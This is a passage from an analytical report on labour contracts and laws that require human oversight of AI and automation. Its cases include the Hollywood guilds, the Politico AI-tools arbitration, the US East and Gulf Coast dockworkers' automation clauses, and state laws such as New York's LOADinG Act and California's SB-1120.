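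The longer contract term gives both sides some certainty, but it could turn out badly for either. The next regular chance to renegotiate comes in 2030, and nobody in 2026 could know how good AI-generated screenplays would be by then. If studios learn to manage with far fewer writers before that, the guild will negotiate from a weaker position, as the New York printers did once the Daily News could publish without them.

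### Actors and directors

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also struck in 2023, for 118 days. It was mainly worried about digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of an actor's face, body or voice. Under the contract that ended the strike, a studio needs an actor's consent to make and use a replica, and must give a reasonably specific description of the intended use. If the studio makes the replica while the actor is working on a film and uses it for new scenes in that film, it generally pays the actor for the days they would have spent performing those scenes.

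Actors can refuse a particular use of their likeness. Screenwriters lack this kind of control because they cannot stop a studio from changing a script. But a studio can ask for consent when it hires an actor, and an unknown actor who refuses may lose the part.

The 2023 contract also protects background actors, the people who fill streets and restaurants behind the main cast. Studios must hire a certain number on union terms before they can use non-union background actors, and they cannot count digital replicas towards that number. Otherwise, a studio could scan a few people once and count the scans towards its quota on later films.

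Actors have weaker protection against "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters that are not copies of any one actor. A studio that wants to use one in place of a human actor must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over payment, but the union cannot veto the character.

The Directors Guild of America reached its agreement in June 2023 without a strike. The companies accepted that generative AI is not a person and that a person must perform the duties of the guild's members. As written, this protects the director's job more firmly than Article 72 protects the screenwriter's, because it reserves the duties for a human. The companies also agreed to consult the director before using generative AI for creative elements of a film, but this is a weaker protection because a studio can listen to the director's objections and go ahead anyway.

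### AI clauses in newsrooms

Journalists have bargained for similar protections, and many also want a say over what their employer publishes. NewsGuild is the main union for American newspaper and online journalists. Its *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* counts more than three dozen contracts with AI clauses.

The clauses differ widely. At the New Republic, AI may assist with editorial work but may not be the primary tool for creating it. The magazine also may not use AI to lay off journalists, cut their pay or fill vacant posts. The ban on filling vacant posts is unusually valuable because ordinary job guarantees often let employers replace people with AI as they leave. The New York Times's technology workers got much less after an eight-day strike. Their contract sets up a committee that meets twice a year, if the union asks, to discuss the possible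 effects of generative AI.

The digital publisher Ziff Davis may use AI to draft whole articles, but its contract requires "the editorial review of human beings with editing responsibilities", according to Nieman Lab. Ziff Davis must also label AI-generated content in publications that carry its journalists' bylines.

### What Politico promised

The best test of whether a union can enforce a promise of human oversight was a dispute at Politico, a political news company owned by the German publisher Axel Springer. Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News belong to the PEN Guild, a NewsGuild unit that ratified its first contract in 2024. The dispute concerned two clauses in that contract.

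The notice clause required Politico to give 60 days' warning of new technology that would "materially and substantively impact" the journalists' duties. The union's chair, Ariel Wittenberg, used those words in an interview quoted by Roush (2025), in *Politico, E&E News union gear up for AI fight*. Politico also had to bargain in good faith before introducing such technology.

The oversight clause applied when Politico or its employees used AI to "supplement or assist in their newsgathering", including collecting and organising information. Such use had to comply with Politico's standards of journalistic ethics and "involve human oversight". Techdirt's *Politico Management Insists "AI" Shouldn't Be Held To Any Sort Of Human* reproduces the wording. The clause did not specify who should provide the oversight, how much they should read or whether they had to approve the result before publication.

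### Two products without an editor

Politico first used AI to publish live summaries of the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and of that autumn's vice-presidential debate. The summaries appeared near the top of its homepage. One used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong person, according to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025). The union complained that Politico removed the errors without publishing corrections.

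The second product, Report-Builder, went live in March 2025. Politico developed it with the company Capitol AI. Subscribers to Politico's expensive professional service could ask for a report on a policy question and receive about 500 words based on Politico's archive. Some reports were badly wrong. One treated *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as current law. Others described the lobbying aims of groups that did not exist.

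Politico argued that neither product came under these clauses. According to the workers interviewed in Reiber (2025), *AI in Court*, Politico first called the live summaries "just transcripts" and said they did not affect reporters' jobs because reporters do not transcribe events. It also argued that the journalists' contract did not cover tools built by its technology and business staff.

Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, made a similar argument at the hearing in July 2025. Asked whether he would publish some of Report-Builder's faulty output as articles, he said no, because the information did not reflect reality. But he maintained that the tool sat "outside the newsroom" because engineers had built it and editors did not review its output (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards*, citing Nieman Lab's account of the transcript).

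Readers had good reason to think the newsroom stood behind Report-Builder's reports, which had headlines, carried Politico's brand and cited its journalists' bylined work. This weakens the reasonable case for treating the tool like a search engine, which is that it answers one subscriber's question from an archive and nobody expects an editor to check every page of search results. Some subscribers may also prefer an imperfect answer now to a checked one tomorrow. Schatz's argument was circular, though, because if a lack of editorial review puts a product outside the newsroom, a company can escape a duty to review its AI by not reviewing it.

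### The ruling and the remedy

The arbitrator ruled on 26 November 2025 that Politico had broken the contract in its use of both the live summaries and Report-Builder. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports the arbitrator's findings that Politico had given neither notice nor a chance to bargain. It had published the live summaries without human editing and outside its normal content system, and had left errors uncorrected. Report-Builder had produced "glaring errors" with no editorial review.

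The arbitrator wrote that AI clearly won if the goal was speed, but that, "as used in these instances", it could not yet match human accuracy and reliability. Politico might be able to answer that criticism better today, since AI has improved a great deal since those products launched. But the contract's duties to give notice and provide human oversight did not depend on how accurate the AI was, so even a perfect report that nobody had reviewed would have raised the question of whether Politico had met them.

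Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision and would honour the contract. They also said the company had to adapt quickly because AI products and technology platforms were changing how people found news (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*).

The two sides then negotiated over the remedy for months. In May 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder permanently and not to bring back the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026). This was a stronger remedy than an order to give proper notice next time.

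The process was slow, however, lasting about 21 months from the union's first grievance in August 2024. Report-Builder seems to have stayed available for about 14 months after its launch, including several months after the arbitrator ruled against it. An employer with a more profitable product might decide that such a delay was worth the eventual penalty.

### How much human oversight the contract requires

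The case shows that a union can enforce even a vaguely worded promise of human oversight if there was no oversight at all. The union could easily prove that nobody had edited the reports, because Politico's own deputy editor-in-chief said so.

The Politico case would have been harder to decide if an editor had glanced at each AI-generated report. Suppose an editor needs 15 minutes to check the facts and citations in a 500-word report. One editor could check 28 in a seven-hour shift, but a popular tool might produce thousands. Politico could have had an editor approve them in batches and argued that the process now involved human oversight. The contract set no minimum time or standard for review, so the next arbitrator would have had to decide whether approval without a proper check was enough.

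Politico's live summaries may already have raised this problem. MediaPost's *AI Fail* says the tool was subject to editorial control but updated so quickly that editors could barely keep up. If so, Politico had editors watching the tool who did not have time to correct it.

The contract's focus on newsgathering also let Politico argue that its products were not covered. Ziff Davis's clause would have been harder to evade, because it applies to AI-created content and names editors as the reviewers. Even that clause may not cover products in which somebody else's AI does the writing. Politico is testing a service that makes its energy reporting available inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to Editor and Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*. A subscriber's AI assistant could then produce much the same report as Report-Builder,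 and no Politico editor could see it before the subscriber did.

The ruling was one of the first on AI protections in a journalists' contract, as Wang notes on the labour law blog OnLabor. Other arbitrators may find it persuasive, but it binds only Politico and its union. Most American journalists could not bring such a case. In 2022 about one in six of those employed at US news outlets belonged to a union, according to a Pew survey cited by Columbia Journalism Review.

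## The automation clauses of the US East and Gulf Coast ports, 2024–2026

Politico's contract called for human oversight of AI without specifying how much. Similarly, the best-known clause in the Atlantic and Gulf coast dockworkers' contract bans machines that run with no human interaction but doesn't specify how much interaction is enough. Other clauses specify much more exactly where a person must be and what that person must do.

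The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) and USMX, the port employers' group, disagreed about automation as their 2018 contract neared its end. In June 2024 the union called off talks because, according to ILA (2024), APM Terminals and the shipping line Maersk were using an automatic gate in Mobile, Alabama, to process trucks without union labour. On 1 October ILA members walked out and closed container ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* calls it the union's first coastwide strike since 1977.

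The dockworkers returned to work after the employers agreed to a 62 per cent raise over six years, but the two sides left automation for later. Talks broke down again in November, this time over semi-automated yard cranes. Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly backed the union, and the two sides settled on 8 January 2025, a week before the next strike deadline.

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) and port employers signed the contract in March 2025. It runs until 30 September 2030 and covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. The top basic wage was $39 an hour before the strike. It has been $54 since October 2026 and will reach $63 in October 2029.

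Early accounts differed on which side had conceded on automation. Lloyd's List (2025) reported that the employers had traded their automation demands for new language on technology. FreightWaves' *Port employers follow ILA, praise Trump for new union contract, avoiding strike* reported that the employers could expand semi-automated machinery if they guaranteed union jobs tied to it. The contract supports parts of both accounts.

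### How much human interaction is enough?

Article XI of USMX and ILA's *Master Contract* (2026) bans fully automated terminals and fully automated container-handling equipment until the contract expires. It defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction", but does not specify how much interaction a machine needs, or when, to fall outside that definition.

Read literally, the definition requires very little human interaction. If a crane lifts a container from the stack, carries it to a waiting truck and pauses until a worker in an office clicks a button to lower it, that one click is human interaction. An employer might argue that a clerk who types in the night's work orders has interacted with every crane that carries them out. The union could answer that someone always has to switch a machine on, so the ban would then cover nothing. An arbitrator would probably agree with the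 union that the clause must require more, but would have to decide how much more because the text does not specify it.

The yard cranes already in use suggest that the threshold is low. The Port of Virginia has used these rail-mounted gantry cranes, which straddle the rows of stacked containers, since 2014 (Journal of Commerce, 2024). The cranes stack containers without an operator, and a person in a control centre later uses them to load the containers onto trucks, according to DredgeWire's *Will automation replace jobs*.

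Dennis Daggett, the ILA's executive vice-president, estimated that 95 per cent of the cranes' work was automatic and that an operator stepped in only for the last six feet above the truck (quoted in Blenkey, 2024, *Rail-Mounted Gantry Cranes at Center of Port Labor Talks Impasse*). Daggett was arguing against the cranes, so his figure may be too high. The 2018 contract used the same definition of full automation, "devoid of human interaction", and the cranes kept running under it. By his estimate, then, a machine could do about 95 per cent of the job without counting as fully automated.

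The new ban is also slightly narrower. The 2018 ban covered all fully automated "equipment", while the new one covers only equipment that handles containers. An automatic gate like the one in Mobile reads and records containers but does not lift them, so the union would probably have to rely on the separate clauses about clerks to stop such a gate.

### The stricter rule for new yard cranes

The contract requires much more human control over yard cranes that ports deploy after the signing. The operator can work remotely, but must have control of both the vertical and the horizontal movement of cargo when the crane is serving a ship or a truck. According to Daggett, the older cranes make most of those movements by themselves.

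"Control" could still mean that the operator drives every movement, or only that the operator can take over from the software at any point. An appendix contains support for both readings. According to the appendix, skilled operators with cameras and anti-sway controls can place containers in stacks with two-inch gaps, which supports having a person drive. But its examples of human operation include ports where people handle the complex tasks and automation does the repetitive ones, which fits the second reading.

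The duty also covers only movements to and from ships and trucks. Cranes sometimes rearrange the stack so that the next containers to leave are near the top, and the clause on operator control does not mention this work. A separate clause requires union clerks to enter the instructions for restacking. A new crane could perhaps restack containers on a clerk's instructions with nobody at its controls, unless the union persuaded an arbitrator that this was full automation.

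The contract requires at least one operator for each new machine when ship work and gate work (trucks coming and going) happen at the same time. When there is only ship work, the local parties negotiate the number, and both USMX and the ILA's national leadership must approve it. The contract sets no minimum for gate work alone, so that is also left to local bargaining.

Under the one-to-one rule, a terminal with 12 new cranes would need 12 operators while a ship is at the berth and trucks are at the gate. Once the ship has left, a local agreement might let four people run all 12 cranes for the trucks. The operators would still technically control each movement, but each would divide their attention between three cranes. The one-to-one rule therefore protects the time operators need for meaningful control, a condition that the Platform Work Directive and the ICO's guidance leave vague.

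Existing cranes keep their old staffing, and Journal of Commerce notes that one worker can run several of them at once. The exception covers many cranes in Virginia, which had 116 such cranes and planned to add 36, according to Labor Notes. If all 116 were in use when the contract was signed, about three-quarters of the port's yard cranes will be exempt from the new rule.

### One added job per crane?

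Labor Notes reported in January 2025, before the full agreement was public, that employers had promised to add one job for each semi-automated crane, including cranes already in use. It also reported that the new workers in New Jersey would maintain the cranes instead of operating them.

Article XI as signed contains no such promise. It requires one operator for each new crane during certain hours and does not apply this rule to old cranes. Local agreements may go further, and the New Jersey maintenance jobs may come from one of them.

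The two versions can require quite different numbers of workers. Suppose a terminal has 36 cranes and would otherwise assign one operator to every three, or 12 in all. Adding one job per crane would bring the total to 48 people, whereas one operator per crane means 36 operators on duty. But a crane may run for much longer than one person's working week. If ship and gate work overlapped for 80 hours a week, each crane would need two full-time operators, and the terminal would have to employ 72. At a quiet terminal where they rarely overlapped, the signed version might require very few extra people.

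The type of job matters too. A mechanic's job keeps a union member employed and may well last longer than a driver's, but it doesn't give anyone control over how the crane moves a container. A port could therefore keep a promise of one maintenance job per crane and still automate every lift.

### The crane cab and the clerk's desk

The contract bans all remote operation of ship-to-shore cranes, the tall cranes that lift containers on and off vessels. The ban guarantees the operator's presence at the crane and makes it hard to have one person run several cranes. It also keeps employers from using remote operation as a first step towards automation, which the union fears.

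The ban on remote operation does less to protect the operator's control of the crane. The rule about vertical and horizontal movement applies to yard cranes, and the contract has no equivalent for ship-to-shore cranes. An employer might propose a ship-to-shore crane that performs most of each lift automatically while an operator sits in the cab. The proposal would have to go through the contract's approval procedure, but the ban would not prevent it.

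Clerks have broader protection. Employers may not use "automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing" to perform clerical functions. These include planning where containers go on a ship, recording working hours and calculating storage charges, so the ban covers some work that takes judgment. A person must therefore plan the loading, but that person still has to follow management's instructions.

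The next sentence of the clause makes the ban less clear. It refers any technology that affects clerks' traditional work to a joint committee, and gives the example of software that reads container numbers from camera images. This software automates clerical work, which includes reading and recording container numbers. The parties presumably meant to allow tools that help a clerk and ban those that replace one, but they did not define the difference.

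The no-strike clause has another oddity. It lists the AI ban among the provisions that permit a work stoppage, but the ban itself contains no right to stop work. The right to withhold labour appears a few paragraphs earlier, in the section on audits. This may be a drafting error, though a union that found AI doing its clerks' work would have an obvious reason to argue that the listing was intentional.

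At the gate, clerks must visually confirm every truck movement "in real time (not from a recording)" and check that the details match the appointment system. The wording seems to allow a live video feed and sets no limit on how many lanes one clerk can watch. One large New Jersey terminal handles nearly 10,000 gate moves a day, according to the ILA. Checking them would take about 21 eight-hour clerk shifts a day at one minute per move, or between three and four at ten seconds per move.

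This clause preserves the clerk's task of checking containers but does not give the clerk authority to hold a truck. A clerk who notices the wrong container leaving can still prevent an expensive mistake. Employers can reasonably complain about paying someone to repeat a check that a camera has just made. Whether the complaint is fair depends on how many mismatches clerks catch that the software misses, which a terminal could count.

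A less noticed clause probably gives clerks more influence. Each terminal must give a few senior clerks read-only access to the records of who entered or changed information in its operating system, the software that tracks containers and assigns work. These clerks also review major updates with management before installation. If the local union objects to an update, the update goes to the joint committee. The clerks can therefore see what the software does and delay changes to it, which few of the reviewers described earlier could do, but they cannot change it themselves.

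### Getting a new machine approved

An employer that wants to buy new technology must first write to the two chairmen of the New Technology Committee and to the local unions. The letter must explain what the technology does, how many people it needs and what work it would create. USMX and the ILA each appoint three members of the committee, so neither side can outvote the other.

1. The employer and the local unions have 120 days to negotiate. The employer can demonstrate the technology during this time, normally for no more than 30 days.
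2. If they fail to agree, the committee has 30 days to settle whatever is left.
3. If the committee fails too, the dispute must go to arbitration within another 30 days.
4. The arbitrator must issue an award within 30 days of the end of the arbitration.

These steps add up to 210 days, plus the hearing, for which the contract sets no time limit. If an employer sent its letter on 1 February 2027 and every step took as long as allowed, the case would reach arbitration on 31 July. After a two-week hearing, the award would be due by 13 September. Deadlines can be extended only if both sides agree. Minor changes that do not affect jobs or hours can skip these steps if both chairmen agree.

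The union can therefore delay a machine but cannot block it indefinitely. An arbitrator might impose staffing that makes the machine unprofitable, or might accept most of the employer's plan. The award applies only to the port or terminal in dispute, so an employer with terminals in five ports may have to repeat the procedure in each.

This is a bigger change from the previous contract than the publicity about job protection suggested. Under USMX and ILA's *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement* (2018), employers could not introduce semi-automated equipment until both sides agreed on staffing and protections. The final step gave an outside adviser and four negotiators 15 days to resolve everything, but did not specify what would happen if they failed, so the union could plausibly treat the agreement requirement as a veto.

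| | 2018 contract | 2024–2030 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Banned if "devoid of human interaction" | Same test, for terminals and container-handling equipment |
| Time for local talks | 90 days | 120 days |
| Later steps | 30, 30 and 15 days | 30 days, 30 days to reach arbitration, then an award within 30 days of its end |
| If nobody agrees | Unclear | An arbitrator decides |
| Staffing of new yard cranes | Left to negotiation | At least one operator per machine while ship and gate work overlap |
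| Fine for breaking the technology rules | None in the automation article | $10,000 a day |

The 2018 article required the two sides to work out how many positions new equipment would affect and to identify similar hours in remaining or new jobs. In the new article, the union also gave up the count of affected positions, though the two sides must still identify what work the technology will create.

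Even so, the ILA is much better protected than it was in the early 2000s, when, according to Daggett, employers could introduce any new equipment they liked after giving 120 days' notice. A union that strongly fears delay tactics might also prefer binding arbitration on staffing to another open-ended argument.

### What a violation costs

The ILA's national leadership can request an audit of new technology. The audit should begin within 60 days, and an outside auditor chosen by both sides must report within 30 days of finishing. If the auditor finds a violation, the terminal pays $10,000 a day into the port's container royalty fund, which pays benefits to its dockworkers.

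Over a full year the fine comes to $3.65 million. Keeping one post filled for all 8,760 hours of the year would cost about $473,000 in base wages at today's top rate of $54 an hour, or about $552,000 at the top rate of $63 from October 2029. Employers also pay at least $19 an hour towards pensions, health care and other benefits, which would bring the total at the 2029 rate to at least $718,000.

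Because the fine is flat, it deters small violations better than large ones. An employer that broke the rules to avoid employing one operator would pay several times what it saved. An employer that eliminated ten round-the-clock posts would save about $5.5 million a year in base wages alone, which is $1.9 million more than the fine. The employer would break even at between six and seven posts on base wages, or at about five if benefit contributions are included.

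The fine deters employers less if the union takes a long time to prove a violation. The contract does not make clear whether the $10,000 a day runs from the start of the violation or from the committee's written notice. Suppose an employer has cut two round-the-clock posts, and the auditor starts 60 days after the union asks for an audit, works for 60 days and reports 30 days later. If the fine runs from the notice, the employer would have saved about $450,000 in base wages over those 150 days before the fine began, plus anything it saved before the union's request. If the fine runs from the start of the violation, the employer would owe $1.5 million for the same 150 days.

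The audit clause covers new technology "that has completed the implementation procedure", so an employer that skipped the procedure could argue that its machine was not open to audit. The union would then have to file a grievance. This may be quicker than an audit, because either side can ask for expedited arbitration once the two chairmen have considered the matter. An arbitrator must convene a hearing within 24 hours of receiving notice and normally gives a short ruling when the hearing ends.

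Employers probably fear a stoppage more than the fine. If a terminal violates the technology rules and refuses to acknowledge it, the ILA can withhold labour without breaking its promise not to strike. It can also refuse to work for an employer that ignores a final decision by the grievance committees. A terminal that admitted the violation and kept paying $10,000 a day might avoid the first kind of stoppage, but would run a considerable risk of the second.

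### The cranes at Norfolk

The first public test of the new clauses came in August 2025, when the ILA sued the Virginia Port Authority and its chief executive, Stephen Edwards, over semi-automated yard cranes at Norfolk International Terminals. The union alleged that the port had gone ahead without the consultation the contract requires. The port was buying 36 cranes for $150 million, according to The New York Sun's *Longshoremen Union Sues To Block Efforts To Improve Automation, Efficiency at Virginia* (2025). In its filing, the union called Virginia the port "most resistant" to the technology rules on either coast.

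The central issue in the case was who had signed the contract. Virginia law forbids state agencies to bargain with unions, so the port authority has a separate operating company, Virginia International Terminals, which employs the dockworkers and is a member of USMX. Chirls (2026) reports in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation* that the authority said it had no obligations under the contract because the operating company was the employer. Judge Jamar Walker dismissed the suit in February 2026, mainly on technical grounds, and left the union free to refile.

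The dismissal did not decide whether the cranes comply with the contract. Six more reached Norfolk in November 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *Port of Virginia North Berth Progresses with Arrival of New RTGs* (2026). The port may have ordered them before the contract existed, but the staffing rule depends on the deployment date, not the order date. Cranes arriving now should each need an operator while ship and gate work overlap.

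The dispute exposes a weakness in the rule that employers must finish the procedure before buying equipment. The rule works if the company that buys the cranes also signed the contract. When a public authority buys them and another company runs them, the union may learn of the purchase too late to negotiate over it. The union can still bring a grievance against the operating company, but by then the authority has paid for the cranes, and an arbitrator may hesitate to leave them idle.

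### Do the cranes make ports more productive?

The employers argue mainly that land is scarce. Most East and Gulf Coast ports cannot expand outwards, so they have to pack containers more tightly to handle more cargo. Rail-mounted cranes can work stacks nine containers wide, compared with six for the usual rubber-tyred cranes. USMX's *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future of the Maritime* (2024) gives the example of a terminal that could handle only 775,000 containers with traditional equipment. After it installed rail-mounted cranes, its volume nearly doubled, and the number of people working there each day rose from about 600 to nearly 1,200.

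This is good evidence that a growing terminal can add jobs while using semi-automation, but weak evidence that the cranes save labour. Volume and staff both roughly doubled, so the number of containers per worker stayed about the same. As with the automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach, some of the new cargo may also have come from other terminals.

Edwards credited the semi-automated cranes with helping Virginia through the cargo surge of 2021 and 2022, when many American ports struggled. But he also credited stronger berths and deeper channels, so the cranes' contribution is hard to isolate. The New York Sun compares about 58 containers an hour at New York and New Jersey with 79 to 113 at some Asian ports, and blames union staffing rules. To show how much the rules slow the work, the comparison would need to account for the size of the ships and the number of cranes working on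 each.

The union denies that the cranes are more productive than equipment with a human driver. Daggett asked, reasonably, why manufacturers could not build human-operated cranes that stack just as densely, and under the new contract employers are in effect expected to try. The ILA also points to the New Jersey terminal with nearly 10,000 gate moves a day. A busy day there was once 1,500, and the union says its members now process the larger number in about the same time. This shows that a unionised terminal can adopt technology and become much faster, but we can't tell whether a more automatic gate would be faster still without knowing how many clerks worked the gate before and after.

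Figures for hours worked per container would settle much of this argument, as they would on the West Coast. The 2018 contract included a commitment to create a reliable system for auditing the jobs that technology creates, which could have supplied some of these figures. By June 2024 the union was complaining that it had waited almost two contract periods for the results. The present contract repeats the commitment without setting a deadline.

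## Laws that reserve a task or post for a person, 2024–2026

Since 2024, several American states and cities have passed laws that reserve certain jobs or tasks for a person. These laws don't depend on a union contract, unlike the automation clauses that dockworkers had to strike for. Unlike the right to human review, they apply even if nobody asks for a person.

### New York's public employees

In its original text, the New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)* (2023) barred state agencies from using automated systems in decisions about public benefits, or about anyone's rights, safety or welfare, without "continued and operational meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained to use it and have the authority to change its decisions. The act also barred agencies from using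 these systems to displace employees or take over their duties.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2024, but the review requirement never took effect. The legislature removed it two months later through the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A00433* (2025). A second act, the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 8295-D* (2025), restored a weaker version in December 2025, which the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8831* (2026) repealed in February 2026. The job protection remained throughout these changes and was extended from state agencies to schools, public universities, counties, cities, towns and villages.

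Under the current law, a public employer's use of AI may not result in the "discharge, displacement or loss of position" of employees or transfer "existing duties and functions currently performed by employees" to an AI system. Suppose a county uses AI to sort benefit applications and moves the clerks who did the sorting to other work at the same pay. The county has transferred an existing duty, even though no clerk has lost a job or any hours.

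The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical history from a free-market think tank, argues that this clause rules out even automation by attrition. That may go too far, because once the last clerk who did the sorting has retired, the county could argue that no employee "currently" performs it. No court has interpreted the wording.

The law covers only AI that can meaningfully influence matters such as the public's safety, welfare or rights. It excludes simple rule-based software, so a county could still replace a clerk with that kind of program.

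The LOADinG Act contains no penalty. A union would probably enforce it by filing a grievance or complaining to the Public Employment Relations Board, which handles disputes in the state's public sector. In September 2025 the Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA) complained to the board that automated systems had taken over case entry at the Nassau County prosecutor's office and that its members had lost overtime as a result. The union relied on bargaining law because the act did not yet cover counties. The act might not have helped much with the overtime anyway, since its displacement clause mentions only "non-overtime" hours. The clause on transferring duties would fit the complaint better, if the software counted as AI. These protections expire on 1 July 2028 unless the legislature renews them.

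### Who may refuse medical care

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Software may not make these decisions, but it may still approve care by itself.

The law also requires the clinician to decide by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. State regulators can inspect the software and fine health plans, and a plan that wilfully breaks the law commits a crime.

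Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each refusal based on medical necessity after 30 June 2026. The director must "exercise independent medical judgment" and "not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". An earlier version would have banned using AI to deny claims. The final law doesn't mention AI, so it applies equally to a director who simply accepts a nurse's recommendation.

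### One refused scan

Suppose a doctor orders a scan for a patient with back pain. The insurer's software recommends refusing payment because it finds no record of six weeks of physiotherapy. The patient did complete it, at another clinic, but the software did not read the scanned attachment containing the notes. A doctor at the insurer sees "physiotherapy not completed", confirms the refusal with a click and opens the next case.

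A law requiring only that a licensed doctor make the decision would have allowed Cigna's reviews, in which licensed doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim.

In California, this refusal is unlawful if the doctor never opened the patient's file, because the law requires "reviewing and considering" the patient's history. The insurer's computer records should show whether she opened it. The case is harder if she spent 30 seconds on the software's summary of the file, because the insurer could argue that she had considered the history in a shorter form.

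Arizona's wording deals better with the software's summary, because a doctor who has read only that summary has little else to rely on. The word "individually" should also rule out signing refusals in batches. But Arizona doesn't list what the doctor must read, and an inspector can't observe independent judgment directly and would have to infer it from records of the doctor's work.

A law that combined the two states' wording would be hard to satisfy without opening the attachment. But neither state's law sets a minimum review time or bans speed targets, so an insurer could still give the doctor more cases than she can read properly.

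California also requires the insurer to give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible for a refusal. Because the doctor can call and ask whether the clinician saw the physiotherapy notes, the clinician has a reason to look for them. Being named also makes the clinician the obvious person to blame for a workload she did not choose, although the regulator fines the health plan.

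### Therapists and college teachers in Illinois

Illinois went further for therapy with its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy to the public. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions, and AI may not communicate therapeutically with clients even if a professional approves. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, and it may help with scheduling, billing and notes. Therapists must get a client's written consent before recording or transcribing a session for AI to process.

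The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate violations and impose penalties of up to $10,000 for each. The act does not define a proper review, so a therapist could approve an AI-written treatment plan without reading it. The ban on AI conversation is much harder to evade, because a therapist has to conduct the whole session.

The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so a company could call its chatbot a self-help resource. The state could answer that the act defines therapy to include services that "improve" someone's mental health, which might cover much of what a supportive chatbot does.

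The state's rule for community colleges is weaker. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0201* requires a qualified faculty member to teach each course and forbids colleges to replace that person with AI "as the sole source of instruction". The word "sole", which was not in an earlier draft, raises the same problem as "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. A college might assign one instructor to 500 students, have her record a weekly introduction and leave the rest to AI. It could then claim that she taught the course and that AI was not the only source of instruction. The act has no penalty clause or limit on class size.

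### Self-checkout lanes

Since 21 September 2025, Long Beach, California, has required large grocery and drug stores to have one employee for every three self-checkout machines. According to LAist's *Long Beach is first city in the nation*, stores must also open a staffed lane before they open any self-checkout and limit self-checkout customers to 15 items. UFCW Local 324, the grocery workers' union that sponsored the rule, describes the employee as "dedicated" in *Long Beach Becomes First City in the Nation*, so a store cannot count someone who is also stocking shelves.

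The penalty starts at $100 per employee per day and rises by $100 a day to a maximum of $1,000, according to California Employment Law Report's *Long Beach Cracks Down on Self-Checkout* (2025). A store with six machines and one attendant would be one person short. If the penalty counts only the missing employee, the store would owe $5,500 for the first ten days and $1,000 for each day after that. Staffing the post for 16 hours a day at $25 an hour would cost $400, so the penalty would exceed the daily saving from the fifth day.

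The city left enforcement mainly to private lawsuits, as city manager Modica (2025) had advised in *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up*. Modica estimated that city enforcement could require three to five more staff and cost $500,000 to $1 million.

Costa Mesa and Santa Ana adopted nearly identical rules in 2026, and in June Rhode Island passed the first statewide law (Rosenquist and Stilley, 2026, *From Long Beach to Providence*). From 1 January 2027, Rhode Island's grocery stores must have one manual checkout for every three self-checkouts, except between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. and in emergencies. This gives customers an alternative to self-checkout, whereas Long Beach also requires staff to watch the machines.

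Rhode Island's penalties are much weaker. A first violation brings only a warning. Later violations bring a daily fine equal to a clerk's pay for a four-hour shift, up to $500. At $25 an hour the fine would be $100, while a cashier for the 12 hours covered by the rule would cost $300. A store might find it cheaper to pay the fine, but one that fails to correct violations also risks action under the state's deceptive trade practices law.

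### Chinese rulings on dismissal

Chinese courts have used labour law that does not mention AI to protect workers from dismissal. In April 2026 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published a ruling about a quality assurance supervisor, identified only as Zhou. He checked sentences generated by AI, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese courts rule companies cannot fire workers simply to replace them* (2026).

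When AI took over that work, the company offered Zhou a lower post and cut his monthly pay from 25,000 yuan to 15,000. After he refused, the company dismissed him and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). Zhou went to arbitration for more and won, and the company then lost in two courts.

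The central question in the dispute was whether replacement by AI was a "major change" that justified ending the contract. The court held that the company was not downsizing or in difficulty, and that continuing the contract was not "impossible" (quoted in KPBS, 2026). In a Beijing case about Liu, who handled data manually, the ruling treated the adoption of AI as the employer's deliberate choice, not an unforeseeable event.

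These rulings protect jobs only to a limited extent. Zhou won compensation but did not get his job back, so another company could still automate if the savings exceeded the compensation. The rulings also give little reason to expect checking AI to become a secure occupation, since Zhou lost that job to AI. Pak (2026), in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, reports that workers remain vulnerable because China's leaders are pushing companies to adopt AI while the economy is weak.

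By contrast, French law lists technological change among the economic grounds for dismissal, as Le Recul's *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal* notes.

### Licence, headcount or judgment

The American laws differ in what they require of the person.

| Law | Who must be human | For what | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Existing public employees | Duties they now perform | No penalty clause |
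| California insurance | A licensed, competent clinician | Refusing care after considering the patient's case | Regulators' fines; wilful violation is a crime |
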